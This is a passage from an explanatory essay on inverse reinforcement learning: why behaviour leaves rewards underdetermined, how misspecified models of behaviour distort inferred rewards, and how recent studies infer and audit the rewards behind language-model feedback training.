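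Researchers could also learn the planner from data. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, learning the planner and the reward in separate steps, and ran into significant practical difficulties. They also cite a 2021 study in which Chan and colleagues tested many models from psychology. In that study, wrong models of behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward, and more accurate models reduced them. This suggests that a model of behaviour doesn't have to be perfect to be useful.

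An observer could also look inside the agent. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker with Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and in this hand the two rewards are exact opposites. If her decision procedure estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half, she appears to want the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's confident manner and calls when that chance is below one half, she appears to want him to win. She calls in both cases, so the evidence about her reward comes from the procedure. To use this evidence, an observer has to know what each part of the procedure represents, which is hard to establish in a brain.

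An anchor action doesn't settle what the agent values. Setting the reward for being out to zero gives the softmax firm a reward of −1.2 for entering and 0.8 for staying in. A firm that prefers low total reward would behave identically with rewards of 1.2 for entering, −0.8 for staying in and zero for being out.

Even with a correct, nonzero anchor, the data can fit either a firm that prefers high totals or one that prefers low totals. If the researcher knows that the reward is 2 for exit and 0 for staying out, a firm that prefers low totals fits the data when entering and staying in each have a reward of −0.6. An anchor supplies information about rewards that the softmax rule leaves undetermined, but it can't show whether the firm follows that rule.

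### Errors about noise, discounting and rationality

Skalse and Abate expect models of behaviour to be wrong in nearly every application, because a complete model would require solving many of the main problems of psychology. For example, people appear to discount the future hyperbolically and to care about risk in ways that standard models leave out. Skalse and Abate therefore ask whether a mostly accurate model gives a mostly accurate reward.

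Skalse and Abate derive necessary and sufficient conditions for an inference about the reward to remain valid when the assumed model of the agent's behaviour is wrong. They analyse three common models, which are optimal choice, the softmax rule used here, and Boltzmann rationality. A Boltzmann-rational agent also randomises, but it values each action as if it would choose perfectly from then on. They consider both whether the inferred reward is equivalent to the true one and how far apart the two are.

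The firm example shows why some errors are much worse than others. The table gives the value of entering, staying for a number of periods and then leaving, compared with never entering. Each row uses the same choice probabilities but a different assumption about how the firm chooses.

| Researcher's assumption | One period | Two periods | Three periods | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | −1.2 | −0.48 | 0.17 | 6 |
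| Shocks are twice their true size | −2.4 | −0.96 | 0.34 | 12 |
| Discount factor is 0.99 | −1.33 | −0.67 | −0.02 | 64.6 |
| Discount factor is 0.5 | −0.61 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| The firm prefers low totals | 1.2 | 0.48 | −0.17 | −6 |

An error about the size of the shocks is the least harmful. It multiplies every difference between policies by the same number, so it doesn't change their ranking, although the researcher would misjudge how much a dollar payment matters to the firm. An error about the discount factor can change the ranking. For example, a researcher who assumes 0.99 instead of 0.9 concludes that three periods in the market aren't worth the cost of entry. Assuming that the firm prefers low totals reverses the ranking.

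Less obvious errors can also change the ranking. Suppose the firm is Boltzmann-rational and has the same true rewards as before, so it enters with probability 0.646 and stays with probability 0.931. A researcher who assumes the softmax rule infers that entering for two periods gains 0.15, when it loses 0.48. Both models describe an agent that usually makes good choices, and either can explain any two choice probabilities, so the researcher can't tell from the firm's record which is right.

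The researcher may also be wrong about which options the agent has. Skalse and Abate cite a 2020 study by Freedman and colleagues, which found that this error can be catastrophic. For example, if a firm stays out of a market because it can't get a licence, a researcher who thinks it could have entered will infer that entry costs are high or profits are low.

Reporting the whole compatible set avoids the risk of choosing the wrong reward from it, but the set itself can still be wrong if the model used to compute it is false. Suppose the dealer in used equipment again says that the scrap value is between 0 and 4. With the correct discount factor of 0.9, the profit is between 0.8 and 1.2. With an assumed discount factor of 0.99, it is between 0.67 and 0.71, a range that is ten times narrower and excludes the true profit of 1. A narrow range can therefore come from a false model as well as from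 good data.

Worst-case methods have the same weakness, because Lazzati and Metelli's guarantee depends on the true reward being in the set. A researcher can make the set more likely to contain the true reward by allowing for mistakes by the agent, or by combining the sets from several discount factors. Both approaches widen the bounds and still require some limit on how wrong the model could be.

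### Inferring what a language model's training rewarded

Researchers have recently used inverse reinforcement learning to study language models trained with human feedback. In this training, a developer first trains a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original, or baseline, model.

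We can treat the prompt x as the state and the whole answer y as the action, with no later states. If training reaches its optimum, the trained model's probabilities are

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(R(x,y)/λ) / Z(x)

Here π₀ is the baseline model, R is the reward, λ is the weight on staying close to the baseline, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging gives

R(x,y) = λ log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + λ log Z(x)

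The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so if the researcher knows λ, behaviour determines the difference in reward between any two answers to that prompt. Behaviour still leaves one number per prompt unknown, just as the firm's behaviour left one per state.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, use this relation to estimate the reward from samples of both models' answers. For each prompt, they mix one answer from the trained model with several from the baseline, and train a network to identify the trained model's answer. The unknown number cancels because all the answers are to the same prompt. They report that the inferred reward had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true reward in every configuration they tested. Language models they trained on the inferred reward won close to half of their comparisons with the original trained models.

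Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that many rewards can produce the same policy. They say their method doesn't need to recover the exact training reward, only one that explains how training changed the model. They then break the inferred reward into features of the text to find any that the model exploits, such as length. The evidence suits this purpose, because the features that separate good from bad answers to the same prompt don't depend on the unknown number.

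In practice, a researcher has far fewer answers than possible texts, so many functions of the text can fit those answers. For example, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained language models with 70 million and 410 million parameters to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the true reward. They then looked for a reward that scored the trained model's outputs above the baseline's by a margin. The reward they found classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one.

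Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward after each of 60 rounds of training. Eight of these rewards performed similarly well as classifiers but gave quite different scores. Some mainly penalised toxic sentences, while others mainly rewarded harmless ones. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength because each reward could reflect a different human preference, and a developer could choose among them. The variety is useful as a warning but is weak evidence about people, because all eight rewards came from the same data and their differences came from the fitting procedure.

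They also trained new language models on the inferred reward. For the smaller model, the measured probability of toxic output was 12.4% before training with feedback, 6.7% with the true reward and 6.2% with the inferred one. The figures for the larger model were 23.7%, 22.2% and 22.3%. The larger model is a weak test of the inferred reward, because even the true reward barely reduced its toxic output.

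### A distribution over rewards

Bou, Patel and colleagues (*The Alignment Auditor*, 2025) report a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. They represent each text as a list of numerical features and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of those features. They start with a prior centred on zero for each weight and update it using pairs of answers, one from the trained model and one from the baseline. The true reward was again a toxicity classifier, and the language models had between 70 million and 8 billion parameters.

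The inferred reward scored the trained model's answer above the baseline's in 75% of pairs for the 1-billion-parameter model and 77% for the 8-billion-parameter model. On a separate test of helpfulness, both figures were about 73%. These percentages are hard to judge on their own, because the trained model and the baseline sometimes give equally good answers, so even the true reward wouldn't score the trained model's answer higher every time.

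Bou and colleagues divided the data into five rounds and used the distribution from each round as the prior for the next. They measured the remaining ambiguity by the log-determinant of the distribution's covariance, which in their method is the sum of the weights' log variances. It fell from −196 with one round to −897 with five, while accuracy stayed about the same. They interpret this as evidence that the reward had become much better identified.

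That interpretation is too strong. With exact Bayesian calculations, dividing the same data into rounds wouldn't change the final distribution. The approximation also treats the weights as independent, which can hide ambiguity. If two features always have the same value, the data can determine the sum of their weights but not how to divide it between them. The correct distribution stays wide for each weight, but the approximation gives both a small variance. Features taken from language models are often correlated, so small variances don't show that only one reward fits the data.

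When Bou and colleagues trained a language model on the reward from the first round, it avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Rewards from later rounds produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. The first round used only a fifth of the data, so the improvement may simply have come from more data. Still, the failure shows that a reward that ranks existing answers well can be unreliable for new ones.

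The distribution also helps to find unreliable scores. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tried to detect the affected answers. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the variance of the inferred reward scored between 0.86 and 0.88, while the toxicity score of the text scored below 0.6. An auditor could use the variance to decide which scores to check by hand.

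Experiments by Bou and colleagues support the claim that the inferred reward can reproduce the effects of a known training reward. This is narrower than their description of the method as a way to verify what language models are truly trying to achieve. Any reward that differs from the true one only by an amount fixed for each prompt would pass the same test. The test also doesn't show that the language model represents or pursues a reward, since a model that had only acquired habits during training could give the same answers.

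### Whether language models have a natural anchor

The baseline model is a reference point, but it isn't an anchor action with a known reward. Suppose the baseline gives a polite answer 90% of the time and a rude one otherwise, and training raises the polite share to 99%. With λ equal to 1, the inferred reward is 2.4 higher for the polite answer than for the rude one. The ordinary softmax rule, which ignores the baseline, gives a difference of 4.6.

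If training had left the polite share at 90%, comparing with the baseline would give 0 and the ordinary softmax rule would give 2.2. The baseline comparison measures only what training added, so an auditor using it could miss a harmful tendency that the baseline already had. The softmax rule includes that tendency but attributes all of the model's behaviour to its reward. Choosing between the methods requires an assumption about how the model came to behave as it does, which an anchor doesn't provide.

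A researcher could fix the unknown number for each prompt by setting the average reward of the baseline's answers to zero. This is the averaged normalisation of van der Laan and colleagues, with the baseline as the reference policy. Bou and colleagues instead use a reward that depends only on the answer, and they standardise the features so that the average text in their training data gets a reward of zero. Both zeros are conventions, so the level of the true reward remains unknown unless someone has measured it.

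Developers presumably reward a refusal more when the request is dangerous than when it is harmless. Refusal is therefore probably unsuitable as an anchor with a reward of zero, although it looks like a more natural choice because it resembles staying out of a market. Suppose refusing a dangerous request earns 2 and complying earns −1, while answering a harmless request earns 2 and refusing it earns −1. An auditor who sets the reward for every refusal to zero would infer rewards of −3 for complying with the dangerous request and 3 for answering the harmless one, instead of −1 and 2.

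The anchored rewards give the correct differences between answers to the same prompt, but the wrong comparison between prompts. The best response to either prompt has a true reward of 2, while the anchored rewards make it 0 for the dangerous request and 3 for the harmless one. This error doesn't matter while each prompt arrives independently. In a longer conversation, where an answer can influence what the user asks next, the auditor would wrongly predict that the model gains by steering users towards harmless requests.
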